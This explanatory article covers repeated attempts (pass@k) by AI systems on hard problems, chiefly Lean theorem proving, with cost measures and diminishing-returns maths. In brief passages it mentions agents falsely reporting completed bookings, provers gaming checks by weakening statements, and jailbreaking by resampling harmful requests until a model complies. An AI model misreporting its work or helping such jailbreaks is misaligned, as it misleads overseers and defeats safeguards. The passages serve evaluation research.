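# Repeated attempts on hard reasoning problems: solve rates, costs and diminishing returns

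## What repeated attempts are and why they are used

Repeated attempts, also called repeated sampling, are a way to improve an AI system's results without changing the system. Someone runs it several times on the same problem, starting fresh each time, and keeps any correct answer. This works because language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, do not give the same answer every time. A model that fails to prove a theorem may well prove it on the next run. How much the extra runs help depends mostly on how often a single run succeeds, and whether they are worthwhile depends on what each run costs.

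### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable tokens more often. Two runs on the same problem diverge at the first token where their draws differ, and each then builds on its own text. Runs on a short factual question will usually still reach the same answer, but on a long proof, one run may set up an induction while the other searches for a counterexample.

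Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the rest to server load. A provider processes many users' requests together in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different sum. These differences can change the answer, and the user can neither control nor see the cause.

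People who plan to make many attempts generally want more variation between them. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested one of their smaller models at a range of temperatures. The best temperature was 0.2 when the model had one try at each problem, and 0.8 when it had a hundred tries and only one had to succeed.

### Attempts, harnesses and checkers

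An attempt, also called a trial or a sample, is one run of a system on one problem from a fresh start. It ends when the system solves the problem, stops, or uses up its budget. An attempt can be much longer than one reply. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), models fixed bugs in real software by using tools to read and edit the code over multiple turns, and the whole exchange counted as one attempt.

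*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a theorem-proving system built at Google DeepMind. In its basic version, an attempt is a chain of episodes. Within an episode, the model repeatedly edits a draft proof in response to error messages from a proof checker. If gaps remain at the end of the episode, the model adds a note on what it has learned, and the next episode starts from the annotated draft. Later episodes therefore depend on earlier ones, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts still holds if the whole chain counts as one attempt.

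A model's harness is the software around it (its tools, its prompts and the loop that keeps it working). *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes Claude, points out that a test of "an agent" tests the model and the harness together. The limits on an attempt also affect solve rates. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical computing tasks, Anthropic measured a 6-percentage-point gap in solve rate between the set-ups with the most and the fewest computing resources. A solve rate therefore means little unless the reader knows the harness, the limits on each attempt and the number of attempts.

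A checker is a procedure that decides whether an attempt's output is correct, and an attempt solves a problem when the checker accepts its output. For a program, the checker is usually a set of tests. For an agent that books flights, the checker looks for the reservation in the database because, as Anthropic notes, an agent can report a booking when no reservation exists. Both kinds of checker can miss errors, and each further attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to be accepted.

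### Lean

Mathematics has a much stricter checker in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. The user states a theorem, then writes a proof as a series of small steps called tactics. Lean processes these one at a time and tracks what remains to be shown. The proof passes only if nothing remains and the kernel, the core program that decides whether proofs are valid, accepts it as a proof of that exact statement. Otherwise it fails, with no partial credit. A placeholder named "sorry" lets people compile a draft that still has gaps, so a finished proof may not contain or rely on it.

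Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns. AlphaProof Nexus had this problem with question 125 in the catalogue of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open questions. The Lean version took "density" to mean natural density, and the system found a proof of that. The statement then had to be changed to "lower density", and the system settled that version too. Bugs in Lean itself are a smaller but real concern. The Lean Language Reference's release note *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* describes a fix for a kernel bug that could have let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. Even so, Lean is about as close to a perfect checker as anyone has for counting solves.

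### pass@1 and pass@k

For one problem, pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Call it p. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is pass@k, read "pass at k". The easiest way to find it is to ask how likely it is that everything fails. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

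If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.2, three attempts all fail with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, which leaves a 49% chance of at least one success. Ten attempts all fail about 11% of the time, which raises that chance to 89%.

| Attempts (k) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 89% | about 1 in 10 million |

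The formula applies to a single problem. For a set of problems, pass@k is the average of the individual values, which can vary widely. Chen and colleagues show three test problems that their model solves in a single sample with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten samples, the chance of at least one success is nearly 100% for the first problem, 84% for the second and 5% for the third. A hundred samples would raise the third to only 39%. In practice p is unknown, so evaluators have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. Their paper gives an unbiased formula for this estimate.

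Everything here depends on the attempts being independent, meaning that they share no information, so the outcome of one does not influence another. This takes some care to arrange. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) test agents on office tasks such as refunds and insurance claims. They reset the database and open a separate tool session for every attempt. Otherwise, a refund from the first attempt could still be in the records when the second began.

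Some systems deliberately share information between subagents. In the more elaborate versions of AlphaProof Nexus, ten subagents read from and add to a shared store of draft proofs. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore count the ten as a single attempt, and they made ten such attempts per problem in their comparison. In the simpler versions the subagents share nothing, so each subagent's run counts as a separate attempt, and the team made a hundred. Independent attempts are not necessarily varied, however. If a model has no workable approach to a problem, its chance of success on each attempt, p, is zero, and a hundred independent attempts will all fail.

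pass@k is easy to confuse with reliability, the chance that *all* k attempts succeed. The paper *τ-bench* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of simulated customer service, named that second quantity pass^k. The two start from the same value at k = 1 and then move apart. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passes 69% of the time on a single run. Over eight runs the chance of at least one pass is 87%, and the chance of eight passes is 44%. A mathematician needs one proof and can throw the failures away, so pass@k is the right measure there. A customer whose refund went wrong gets nothing from the seven that went right.

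Pass@1 also doesn't show how reliable a model is. On the same benchmark, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash score almost the same on a single run, at 29% and 28%, but the chance of passing all eight of eight runs is 0% for Kimi and 18% for Gemini. Gemini apparently gets a core of tasks right nearly every time, while Kimi's successes are scattered. Majority voting, which picks the answer that most attempts agree on, differs from pass@k because one correct answer among ten is enough for pass@k but would lose the vote.

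According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current system, and neither predicts nor limits what the system could do after further training. More training may turn occasional success into regular success, but a high pass@k does not predict that it will.

### Early history

The measure comes from research on code generation. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) translated line-by-line descriptions of programs into C++ and reported the share translated correctly within a set number of trials. The most probable translation was correct about a quarter of the time, and with 100 trials the share rose to 44.7%. These trials were not independent, since the search worked down from the most probable combination of lines and used compiler errors to decide what to try next.

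Two years later, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI credited the metric to that work and made its independent-sample version standard. Their model, Codex, wrote short Python functions for 164 hand-written problems, and unit tests checked the functions. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

DeepMind's AlphaCode then used far more samples, generating up to a million programs for each programming contest problem (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*). The researchers first had to build better tests, because existing problem collections had false positive rates between 30% and 60%. Their tests reduced the rate to 4%. Because contests penalize wrong submissions, AlphaCode submitted at most ten programs per problem. To choose them, it discarded every program that failed the example tests printed with the problem,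 which removed about 99%, and then grouped the rest by behavior. The paper calls this measure 10@k, to distinguish it from pass@k, which allows all k samples to be checked. The best version solved 21.0% of the validation problems with a thousand samples per problem and 34.2% with a million.

### Why the number of attempts matters now

The choice of k, the number of attempts, was mostly a technical detail while attempts were cheap. In 2024 Brown and colleagues paid about 0.7 cents per attempt at a software repair with an inexpensive model, so a hundred attempts would have cost less than a dollar. Open mathematical problems cost much more. AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it tried, at a few hundred dollars per problem. For the six that Tsoukalas and colleagues plot, the mean cost of a success ranges from tens of dollars to roughly a thousand, depending on the problem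 and the version of the agent. At $100 per attempt, a hundred attempts would cost $10,000, so whoever is paying has to decide whether to spend money on a tenth attempt at one problem or a first attempt at another.

The same arithmetic matters to safety evaluators, who test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended network. If no attempt succeeds, they eventually have to stop and report that it cannot. Brown and colleagues observe that any model that gives every possible output a non-zero probability would eventually solve every problem, given unlimited samples. A claim that a model cannot do something therefore only makes sense for a given number of attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, ten attempts will all fail 82% of the time, and the evaluator will probably report no success. An attacker who can pay for a hundred attempts, and can tell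 when one has worked, has an 87% chance of succeeding.

A long run of failures can also mean that something is wrong with the test. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails all of 100 attempts at a task, the task is most likely broken, and recommends writing a reference solution to prove that it can be done. This is sound advice for tasks whose authors know the answer, but open problems have no reference solution. On those, 100 failures would be unsurprising whether the problem is beyond the model or the model has a fraction of a percent chance of solving it on each attempt.

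## Counting what an attempt costs

The cost of an attempt depends on the model, the harness and how long the attempt runs. Most of the money usually goes to the company that runs the model, which charges per token, at different prices for different kinds of token.

### Token prices

At each turn, an agent's harness sends the model the conversation so far (the problem, the draft proof, the error messages), and the model replies with reasoning and an action, such as an edit to the proof. The tokens sent to the model are input, and the tokens it generates, including its reasoning, are output. By the fiftieth turn, the model may have received the problem statement fifty times. Providers avoid most of the reprocessing by storing the results of processing earlier text in a cache, and they charge much less for input read from the cache. Some also charge extra for adding text to it.

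Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, describe a simple theorem-proving harness of that name, built at Meta, and list the prices they used to work out its costs. These are some of them, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Uncached input | Cached input | Cache write (five minutes) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 6.25 | 25.00 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 0.50 | no separate charge | 30.00 |
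| Gemini 3.1 Pro (shorter inputs) | 2.00 | 0.20 | no separate charge | 12.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.14 | 0.0028 | no separate charge | 0.28 |

Output tokens cost 50 times as much as cached input tokens for Claude Opus and 100 times as much for DeepSeek V4 Flash. With Claude Opus, writing text to the cache for five minutes costs $6.25 per million tokens instead of the usual $5 for input, but each later read costs only 50 cents, so caching saves money from the first reread. Google doubles the price of all input and raises the output price by 50% when a call to Gemini 3.1 Pro contains more than 200,000 input tokens, so the late turns of a long attempt can cost more per token than the early ones.

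To find the token cost of an attempt, multiply the number of tokens of each kind by its price and add up the results. The total number of tokens is a poor substitute. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, built a prover called AxProverBase, and Moalla and colleagues compared it with h1 on 100 competition problems, using the same model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a $20 cap per problem. h1 solved all 18 problems that AxProverBase solved, and 51 more. Here is the average token use on those 51, priced at 50 cents per million for uncached input, 5 cents for cached input and $3 for output:

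| | AxProverBase | h1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 4.2 million ($2.12) | 4.9 million ($2.45) |
| Cached input | almost none | 18.2 million ($0.91) |
| Output | 6.0 million ($17.91) | 0.6 million ($1.88) |
| Total | 10.2 million ($20.03) | 23.8 million ($5.25) |

h1 used more than twice as many tokens for about a quarter of the money. Part of the gap arises because AxProverBase failed on these problems and kept going until it reached the cap, but its average token also cost about nine times as much. After each round of feedback, AxProverBase writes out a complete new proof, which takes a lot of output and leaves little text to reuse. h1 makes small edits to a saved file within one continuing conversation, so most of its input comes from the cache.

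### Tools, checking and hardware

Some systems also use a second model to check the first one's work, which adds to the cost. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) describes a harness that starts a fresh reviewer session whenever Lean accepts a proof. The reviewer looks for tricks such as a weakened statement or a redefined term. On a set of competition problems, the prover cost an average of $3.52 per problem and the reviewer $1.20, about a quarter of the total.

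Token prices do not cover the ordinary processors that Lean runs on. Logical Intelligence reports in *Aleph prover* (2026) that Aleph Prover, another theorem-proving system, made an average of 2,538 calls to Lean per problem, with a maximum of 37,061. Published costs can also leave out whole components. Moalla and colleagues point out that the published costs for the full version of AlphaProof Nexus do not include its use of AlphaProof, a separate DeepMind prover.

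Teams that run a model on their own hardware have no token bill. Moalla and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Flash this way and reported an "API-equivalent cost" of $1.08 per problem, which is what the same tokens would have cost at DeepSeek's public prices. Their records did not show which input had come from the cache, so they worked out from the transcripts that about 92% of it could have. The estimate depends heavily on that figure because uncached input costs fifty times as much as cached input for this model.

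When an attempt costs nothing, something has usually broken. While Lwin was testing another prover, Numina-Lean-Agent, an expired credential and a spending limit stopped some tasks before they called the model. The harness recorded them as failed proofs. Lwin found sixteen such records by looking for zero token use and ran the tasks again. In one batch, all five reruns succeeded. Leaving these records in the results would have made the system look cheaper and weaker than it was.

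### How much work fits in one attempt

Two systems can each make one attempt per problem and do very different amounts of work. Moalla and colleagues give the example of Goedel-Architect, which plans a proof as a network of smaller results and can revise the plan up to 16 times within one attempt. One AxProverBase attempt allows 50 rounds of writing and correcting a proof. Both teams report the result as pass@1, the share of problems solved in one attempt. Requena and colleagues compare AxProverBase with another system, Hilbert. Their pass@1 scores on the same benchmark are similar, at 54.7% for AxProverBase and 55.9% for Hilbert, but AxProverBase used 4.2 million tokens per problem and Hilbert used 1,880 million, nearly 450 times as many.

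The meaning of N in pass@N has also changed over time for theorem provers. In *Anthropic in IMO/Putnam/PutnamBench/Erdos* (Xue, 2026), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, the researcher Jason Rute explained that N originally counted separate outputs from a language model. Researchers then applied the term to search programs that might call a model thousands of times in one run. Some now write pass@64\*1000 for 64 runs of up to 1,000 calls each, while others report only the 64. Rute gave the example of Hilbert and Aleph Prover, which take similar approaches and both use a lot of computation, but appear on the same leaderboard with vastly different values of N.

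Ideally, researchers would compare computation by counting arithmetic operations. Companies with closed models rarely publish enough information for that, so Moalla and colleagues use dollars as a proxy. The proxy works best when both systems use the same model, because prices are then the same and any difference in cost comes from how each system uses the model. When the models differ, a lower price may reflect a smaller model or a lower profit margin, and prices also fall over time.

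### Four measures of cost

Suppose a system makes one attempt at each of n problems and spends c_i dollars on problem i. Its "cost" could then mean any of four figures.

- The budget cap, B, is the most that an attempt may cost. Actual spending can go slightly over, because the last call to the model may cross the limit.
- Mean spend is the average cost per problem with failures included: (1/n) × Σ min(c_i, B). The "min" means that each problem counts for its actual cost or the cap, whichever is smaller.
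- Cost given success is the average of c_i over the solved problems only.
- Cost per solve is total spending, failures included, divided by the number of problems solved. It equals mean spend divided by the solve rate.

Suppose a system attempts four problems with a cap of $50 on each. It solves the first for $2 and the second for $10, then spends the full $50 on each of the other two without solving them. Mean spend is $112 / 4 = $28 per problem, cost given success is $12 / 2 = $6, and cost per solve is $112 / 2 = $56. Someone budgeting for a similar run needs the $28 or the $56, because the $6 excludes the money spent on failures and nobody knows in advance which attempts will succeed.

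The same records show what a lower cap would have done. With a cap of $5, the system would still have solved the first problem for $2 and would have stopped at $5 on the other three. That gives one solve, a mean spend of $4.25 and a cost per solve of $17. Moalla and colleagues use this method on a single run to draw a whole curve of cost against problems solved. The method assumes that the system would have worked the same way under a smaller cap, which is reasonable for h1, whose prompt describes compute as "effectively unlimited". The assumption is less safe for a system that can see its remaining budget and plan around it.

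Cost given success leaves out the money spent on failed attempts, which can be a large sum. Moalla and colleagues spent $6,000 on eleven attempts at one theorem in group theory, and all eleven failed, although h1 did prove the theorem with GPT-5.6 Sol. Mean spend would include the full $6,000, but cost given success is undefined when every attempt fails.

### Why a second attempt can lower the average cost

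Adding an attempt sounds as if it must cost more, but it can make the average search cheaper. Moalla and colleagues give a hypothetical example. An attempt solves the problem at a cost of $1 with probability 0.8, solves it at $100 with probability 0.1, and fails at $100 with probability 0.1. A single attempt therefore succeeds 90% of the time, and

- cost given success = (0.8 × $1 + 0.1 × $100) / 0.9 = $12
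- mean spend = 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $100 = $20.80.

Now run two independent attempts side by side, spending at the same rate, and cancel both as soon as either finds a proof. At least one finds a quick proof with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and the pair then costs $2. With probability 0.04 neither does, and both run on to $100, for a total of $200. Even then at least one of them usually succeeds at the end. Both fail with probability only 0.1² = 0.01, which leaves a probability of 0.03 for a slow success. The pair succeeds 99% of the time, and

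- cost given success = (0.96 × $2 + 0.03 × $200) / 0.99 = $8
- mean spend = 0.96 × $2 + 0.04 × $200 = $9.92.

Cost per solve falls as well, from $23.11 to $10.02.

The saving comes from avoiding the few attempts that cost far more than the rest. With a single attempt, slow cases happen only 20% of the time but account for $20 of the $20.80 mean cost. A second attempt doubles the price of a slow search but makes one five times less likely, so slow cases now contribute $8. The contribution from quick cases rises from $0.80 to $1.92. A third and a fourth attempt would lower the mean cost further, to $5.38 and $4.63, but a fifth would raise it to $5.16, because slow searches would be so rare that the extra attempt would mostly add a dollar to quick ones.

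This result depends on cancelling one attempt when the other succeeds. If both always ran to their own end, they would cost $41.60 on average, twice as much as one. The comparison also depends on the cap. Two long attempts are better than one, but a single attempt that stops after $1 succeeds 80% of the time for a mean spend of $1, so two long attempts are not the cheapest way to get a moderate chance of success.

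Real costs can have long tails too. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025), an earlier report on the same system, states that Aleph Prover had solved 637 competition problems for $34,544. It solved 500 of them in a first run with a $100 cap, and the other 137 in a second run with a $300 cap and a more expensive mix of models. Those 137 were about a fifth of the solved problems but accounted for two-thirds of the cost. Parallel attempts do not necessarily save money when costs are spread like this, though. In the hypothetical example, luck alone decides whether an attempt is quick or slow. If a problem is simply hard, every attempt at it will be slow, and a second one mainly doubles the cost.

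### Comparing costs on PutnamBench

The benchmark behind several of these figures is PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from the Putnam undergraduate mathematics competition, with statements written in Lean. (It had 660 until late 2025.) Teams that publish results on it follow different conventions:

| System | Solved | Published figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Architect (pass@4) | 597 | $985.67 | The whole run, or $1.47 per problem |
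| Aleph Prover, December 2025 | 637 | $54 | Average over solved problems |
| Aleph Prover, August 2026 | 672 | $73.98 | Average over all problems |
| Hilbert | 462 of 660 | about $244 | An outside estimate per problem |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 10 H20-days | Chip time allowed per problem |
| FORALL-LEAN-AGENT | 672 | $4.72 | Average over all problems, review and retries included |

Aleph's average of $54 per solved problem leaves out the 35 problems it had not solved. If each of those reached the caps on both runs, they cost about $14,000 in total, and the cost per solve was closer to $76. The published average also rose as Aleph solved more problems, from $23 at 500 to $54 at 637, $68 at 668 and $74 at 672. The hardest problems came last and cost the most, so when the average covers only solved problems, a system that fails on the hardest ones can look cheaper than one that solves them.

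By August 2026 Aleph had solved every problem, so the average over solved problems was the same as the average over all problems. However, Logical Intelligence had found and fixed errors in the Lean statements of 28 problems, and it did not count attempts made before a fix. Excluding them seems fair, since some of those statements may have been impossible to prove, but those attempts still cost money.

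The Hilbert entry combines two runs. Its 462 solves came from a run with many attempts per problem, for which the team did not track computation. The Goedel-Architect team estimated the $244 from statistics on a separate pass@1 run that solved 55.9% of the problems. The AxProverBase entry has a similar problem. Lwin lists its average of $12.60 in a table of PutnamBench results, but Requena and colleagues calculated that average over five benchmarks, including PutnamBench.

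Spending caps are especially easy to mistake for costs. For the twelve problems of the 2025 competition, Numina reported a cap of $1,800, while h1 with GPT-5.2 solved all twelve for $565. Numina may have spent much less than its cap, so these figures don't show that h1 was three times cheaper. On the hardest of the twelve, Numina's budget was $1,000 and h1's run cost $81.52.

A single team can report very different costs for the same number of solves. With Claude Opus 4.7, h1 solved all twelve of the 2025 problems at $105.82 per problem when Moalla and colleagues allowed four attempts at each and counted the failures. The cost was $29.01 per problem when they took the best of six attempts and counted only successful ones. For the full benchmark with GPT-5.5, they report $17.86 per problem assuming parallel attempts stop at the first proof, and $20.99 counting everything they ran.

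### The pricing error in FrontierMath Erdős

Even a well-defined cost measure is wrong if it uses the wrong prices. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models one attempt each at 68 open conjectures, with a cap of $300 per attempt. One model was a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had not yet published its prices, so the harness used those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that the harness stopped at $300 had actually cost between $545 and $572.

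Adamczewski and Bloom still had the token counts, so they could recalculate every cost at the correct prices. The true cost was between 1.8 and 2.0 times the recorded one, depending on the mix of tokens, so no single correction factor would have worked. They then counted a solve only if its corrected cost was $300 or less. Two solves qualified, at $218 and $247. They left a third, a disproof of Erdős's problem 1, out of the score because it had cost $405. They reasoned that the failures needed no such check, because an attempt that failed with more than $300 would also have failed with $300.

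The recalculation could not correct the budget figures shown to the model while it was working. The tool that displayed its remaining budget also used the wrong prices, so when an attempt had really cost $300, it showed about $160 spent and $140 left. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that the model might have behaved differently with the correct figures, but they preferred an imperfect result to discarding the run. For instance, the model might have finished the $405 disproof for under $300 if the tool had shown how little budget was left.

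If every attempt had been cut off at $300, the 68 attempts would have cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solve, although the two successful attempts cost only $233 on average. The actual total was higher because the failed attempts ran well past $300. Adamczewski and Bloom's figures imply that it was around $37,000.

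## Why each further attempt adds less

Ten attempts at a problem rarely do ten times as well as one, for two reasons. First, a later attempt matters only if all the earlier ones failed, so it is often unnecessary and adds no cost if skipped. Second, a system solves the easy problems in a set first, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones, where each solve costs more.

### One problem with a known chance of success

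Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The k-th attempt makes a difference only if the first k − 1 have all failed, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(k−1). It then succeeds with probability p, so it adds

p(1 − p)^(k−1)

to the chance of a solve. This is the marginal gain of the k-th attempt. With p = 0.2, the first attempt adds 20 percentage points, the second 16, the third 12.8 and the tenth 2.7.

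To find how many attempts give a 95% chance of success, set 1 − (1 − p)^k equal to 0.95 and solve for k:

k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, a 95% chance of at least one success takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) attempts, rounded up. That is 5 attempts at p = 0.5, 14 at p = 0.2, 299 at p = 0.01 and 2,995 at p = 0.001. For small p, the number is close to 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p.

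On a very hard problem, the gains from further attempts shrink slowly. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (p = 0.001), a hundred attempts give a 9.5% chance, about 95 times the chance from one. The hundredth attempt still adds 91% as much as the first.

### Why the cost per solve stays the same

Now let each attempt cost c, and stop as soon as one succeeds. The second attempt takes place with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)^2, and so on. With at most k attempts, the mean spend is therefore

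c × [1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(k−1)] = c(1 − (1 − p)^k)/p.

The part in brackets on the right, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is just pass@k. Rearranging gives

pass@k = (p/c) × mean spend.

So the solve rate rises in a straight line with mean spend, and the cost per solve is c/p whatever the value of k. Here are the figures for p = 0.2 and c = $100:

| Attempts allowed | Budget cap | Solve rate | Mean spend | Cost per solve |
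|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 20.0% | $100 | $500 |
| 3 | $300 | 48.8% | $244 | $500 |
| 10 | $1,000 | 89.3% | $446 | $500 |
| 30 | $3,000 | 99.9% | $499 | $500 |

Returns diminish sharply when measured against the budget cap, since going from 10 attempts to 30 triples the cap and adds about 11 points to the solve rate. They do not diminish per dollar actually spent. The tenth attempt adds only 2.68 points, but it runs only 13.4% of the time, so it adds $13.42 to the mean spend, which is again $500 per solve. The same runs can therefore plot as a curve or a straight line, depending on which cost is on the horizontal axis.

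As with the parallel attempts described earlier, the result depends on stopping at the first success. Running all ten attempts to the end costs $1,120 per solve. Attempts can differ in cost, and successful ones can be cheaper than failed ones, as long as the average cost of an attempt does not depend on how many have already failed.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compares the economic efficiency of language models using c/p, the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success, and sets it to infinity when p is zero. When p is known, it makes sense to keep trying until an attempt succeeds if a solve is worth more than c/p, and not to start if it is worth less. Nine failures are no reason to stop, because the tenth attempt has the same chance and the same price as the first.

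### Problems of mixed difficulty

Real problem sets mix easy and hard problems. If half the problems in a set have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, one attempt at each problem solves 25.5% of the set on average, ten attempts solve 54.7% and a hundred solve 81.7%. Ten attempts solve 99.9% of the easy problems but only 9.6% of the hard ones.

Putting the average p into the formula for a single problem always overestimates the solve rate when problems differ in p and the system gets more than one attempt. Here the average is 0.255, which gives 94.7% for ten attempts, 40 points too high. The easy problems raise the average p, but further attempts at them add nothing once the system has solved them.

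The next table shows how the pool of unsolved problems changes in this example. Each attempt costs $100, and work on a problem stops when it is solved.

| Attempt | Easy problems' share of the pool beforehand | Average chance of success | Cost of each added solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 25.5% | $392 |
| 2nd | 34% | 17.4% | $573 |
| 3rd | 20% | 11.0% | $913 |
| 6th | 3% | 2.6% | $3,908 |
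| 11th | 0.1% | 1.1% | $9,498 |

Returns diminish per dollar spent as well as per attempt allowed. The cost of each added solve climbs toward $10,000, which is c/p for a hard problem, and then levels off because almost all the remaining problems are hard. After that, the solve rate again rises linearly with mean spend, but much more slowly. The average cost per solve also rises but stays below the cost of an added solve. It is $392 with one attempt, $1,056 with up to ten and $4,002 with up to a hundred.

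Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, gives an exact formula for how fast the pool gets harder. If the unsolved problems have an average success chance m, and those chances have variance v, then after one more round the average among the remaining problems is

m − v/(1 − m).

In the example, m is 0.255 and v is 0.060, which gives the 17.4% in the second row. If all the problems were equally hard, v would be zero and the average would not change. Huang proves that the cost of an added solve never falls from one attempt to the next, provided each problem's p stays fixed and the attempts are independent and cost the same.

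Huang then works through records from OpenHands, a coding agent, which had used GPT-5 to attempt each of 500 software repairs four times. If the agent had stopped at its first success on each repair, it would have solved 59.7% of them with one attempt and 70.0% with up to four. The average cost per solve would have risen from $0.70 to $1.32, but each solve added by the second attempt would have cost $3.02, by the third $6.96 and by the fourth $10.14. If a repair is worth $5, the third attempt costs more than it returns, even though the average cost per solve stays well below $5.

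Part of that increase arose because the remaining repairs also tended to cost more per attempt. The cost per solve was 1.90 times as high with four attempts as with one. Huang's figures imply that it would still have been about 1.75 times as high if every attempt had cost the same, so most of the increase came from differences in p.

### From mixed difficulty to a power law

With only two levels of difficulty, the curve has two distinct phases. A smooth range of difficulty gives a simpler pattern. Suppose p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The first attempt leaves half the problems unsolved. The average p among those is 1/3, so the second attempt leaves 2/3 of them, the third leaves 3/4 of what remains, and so on. After k attempts the share still unsolved is

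1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × k/(k + 1) = 1/(k + 1).

Nine attempts leave 10% of the problems unsolved, and 99 attempts leave 1%. If every problem had a 50% chance of being solved on each attempt, nine attempts would leave only 0.2% unsolved.

The same reasoning works for the Beta distribution, a family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). The uniform case above is a = b = 1. When a is small, many problems have p close to 0.

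A problem remains unsolved after n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. Multiplying the density by this factor only changes the exponent of (1 − p), so the unsolved problems follow a Beta(a, b + n) distribution, as Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, point out. Their average chance of success is a/(a + b + n), and the next attempt leaves a fraction

1 − a/(a + b + n)

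of them unsolved. The share unsolved after k attempts is the product of these fractions from n = 0 to n = k − 1. When n is large, each fraction is close to 1 − a/n, and its logarithm is close to −a/n. The sum of 1/n up to k grows like ln k, so the logarithm of the whole product is about −a ln k plus a constant. Therefore

share unsolved ≈ C × k^(−a).

The constant C is Γ(a + b)/Γ(b), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The parameter b affects only this constant.

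This is a power law: whenever the number of attempts grows by a given factor, the share unsolved shrinks by a fixed factor. With a = 0.5, halving the failures takes four times as many attempts, however many there have already been. Compare two sets with the same 10% solve rate on a single attempt:

| Attempts | Unsolved if every problem has p = 0.1 | Unsolved if p follows Beta(0.5, 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
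| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 20% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 6.5% |

Attempt n + 1 solves, on average, a fraction a/(a + b + n) of the problems still unsolved, so at c per attempt, each added solve costs an average of c(a + b + n)/a. For the Beta(0.5, 4.5) set and $100 attempts, that is $1,000 on the first attempt, $3,000 on the 11th and $21,000 on the 101st. The cost never levels off, because the distribution includes problems with chances of success arbitrarily close to zero.

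When a is 1 or less, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite. Each problem takes a finite number of attempts on average, 1/p, but the rare problems with very small p take so many that the average across all problems diverges. Meir and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.34, well below 1, for a small Llama model on Python programming problems.

### Where the power law comes from, and when it fails

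Researchers observed the power law before they could explain it. Brown and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the average pass@k falls roughly as a power of k. Once most problems are solved, this quantity nearly equals the share still unsolved. The finding was puzzling because, on any one problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially, which is much faster.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual problems behind these averages. Its data come from Pythia, a family of small open models, on 128 competition mathematics problems, and from work by Hughes and colleagues on jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends many variations of a harmful request until a model complies. In both cases the curves for single problems were exponential, but for most of the models the average over problems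 was a power law.

Each further attempt adds less because the problems still unsolved are increasingly those with a low p, the chance of solving a problem in a single attempt. After k attempts, a system has solved nearly all the problems with p well above 1/k and almost none of those with p well below it, so the share unsolved is roughly the share with p below 1/k. If the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(a−1), that share is proportional to (1/k)^a, which is a power law in k. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent a can arise only from a density of that form near zero.

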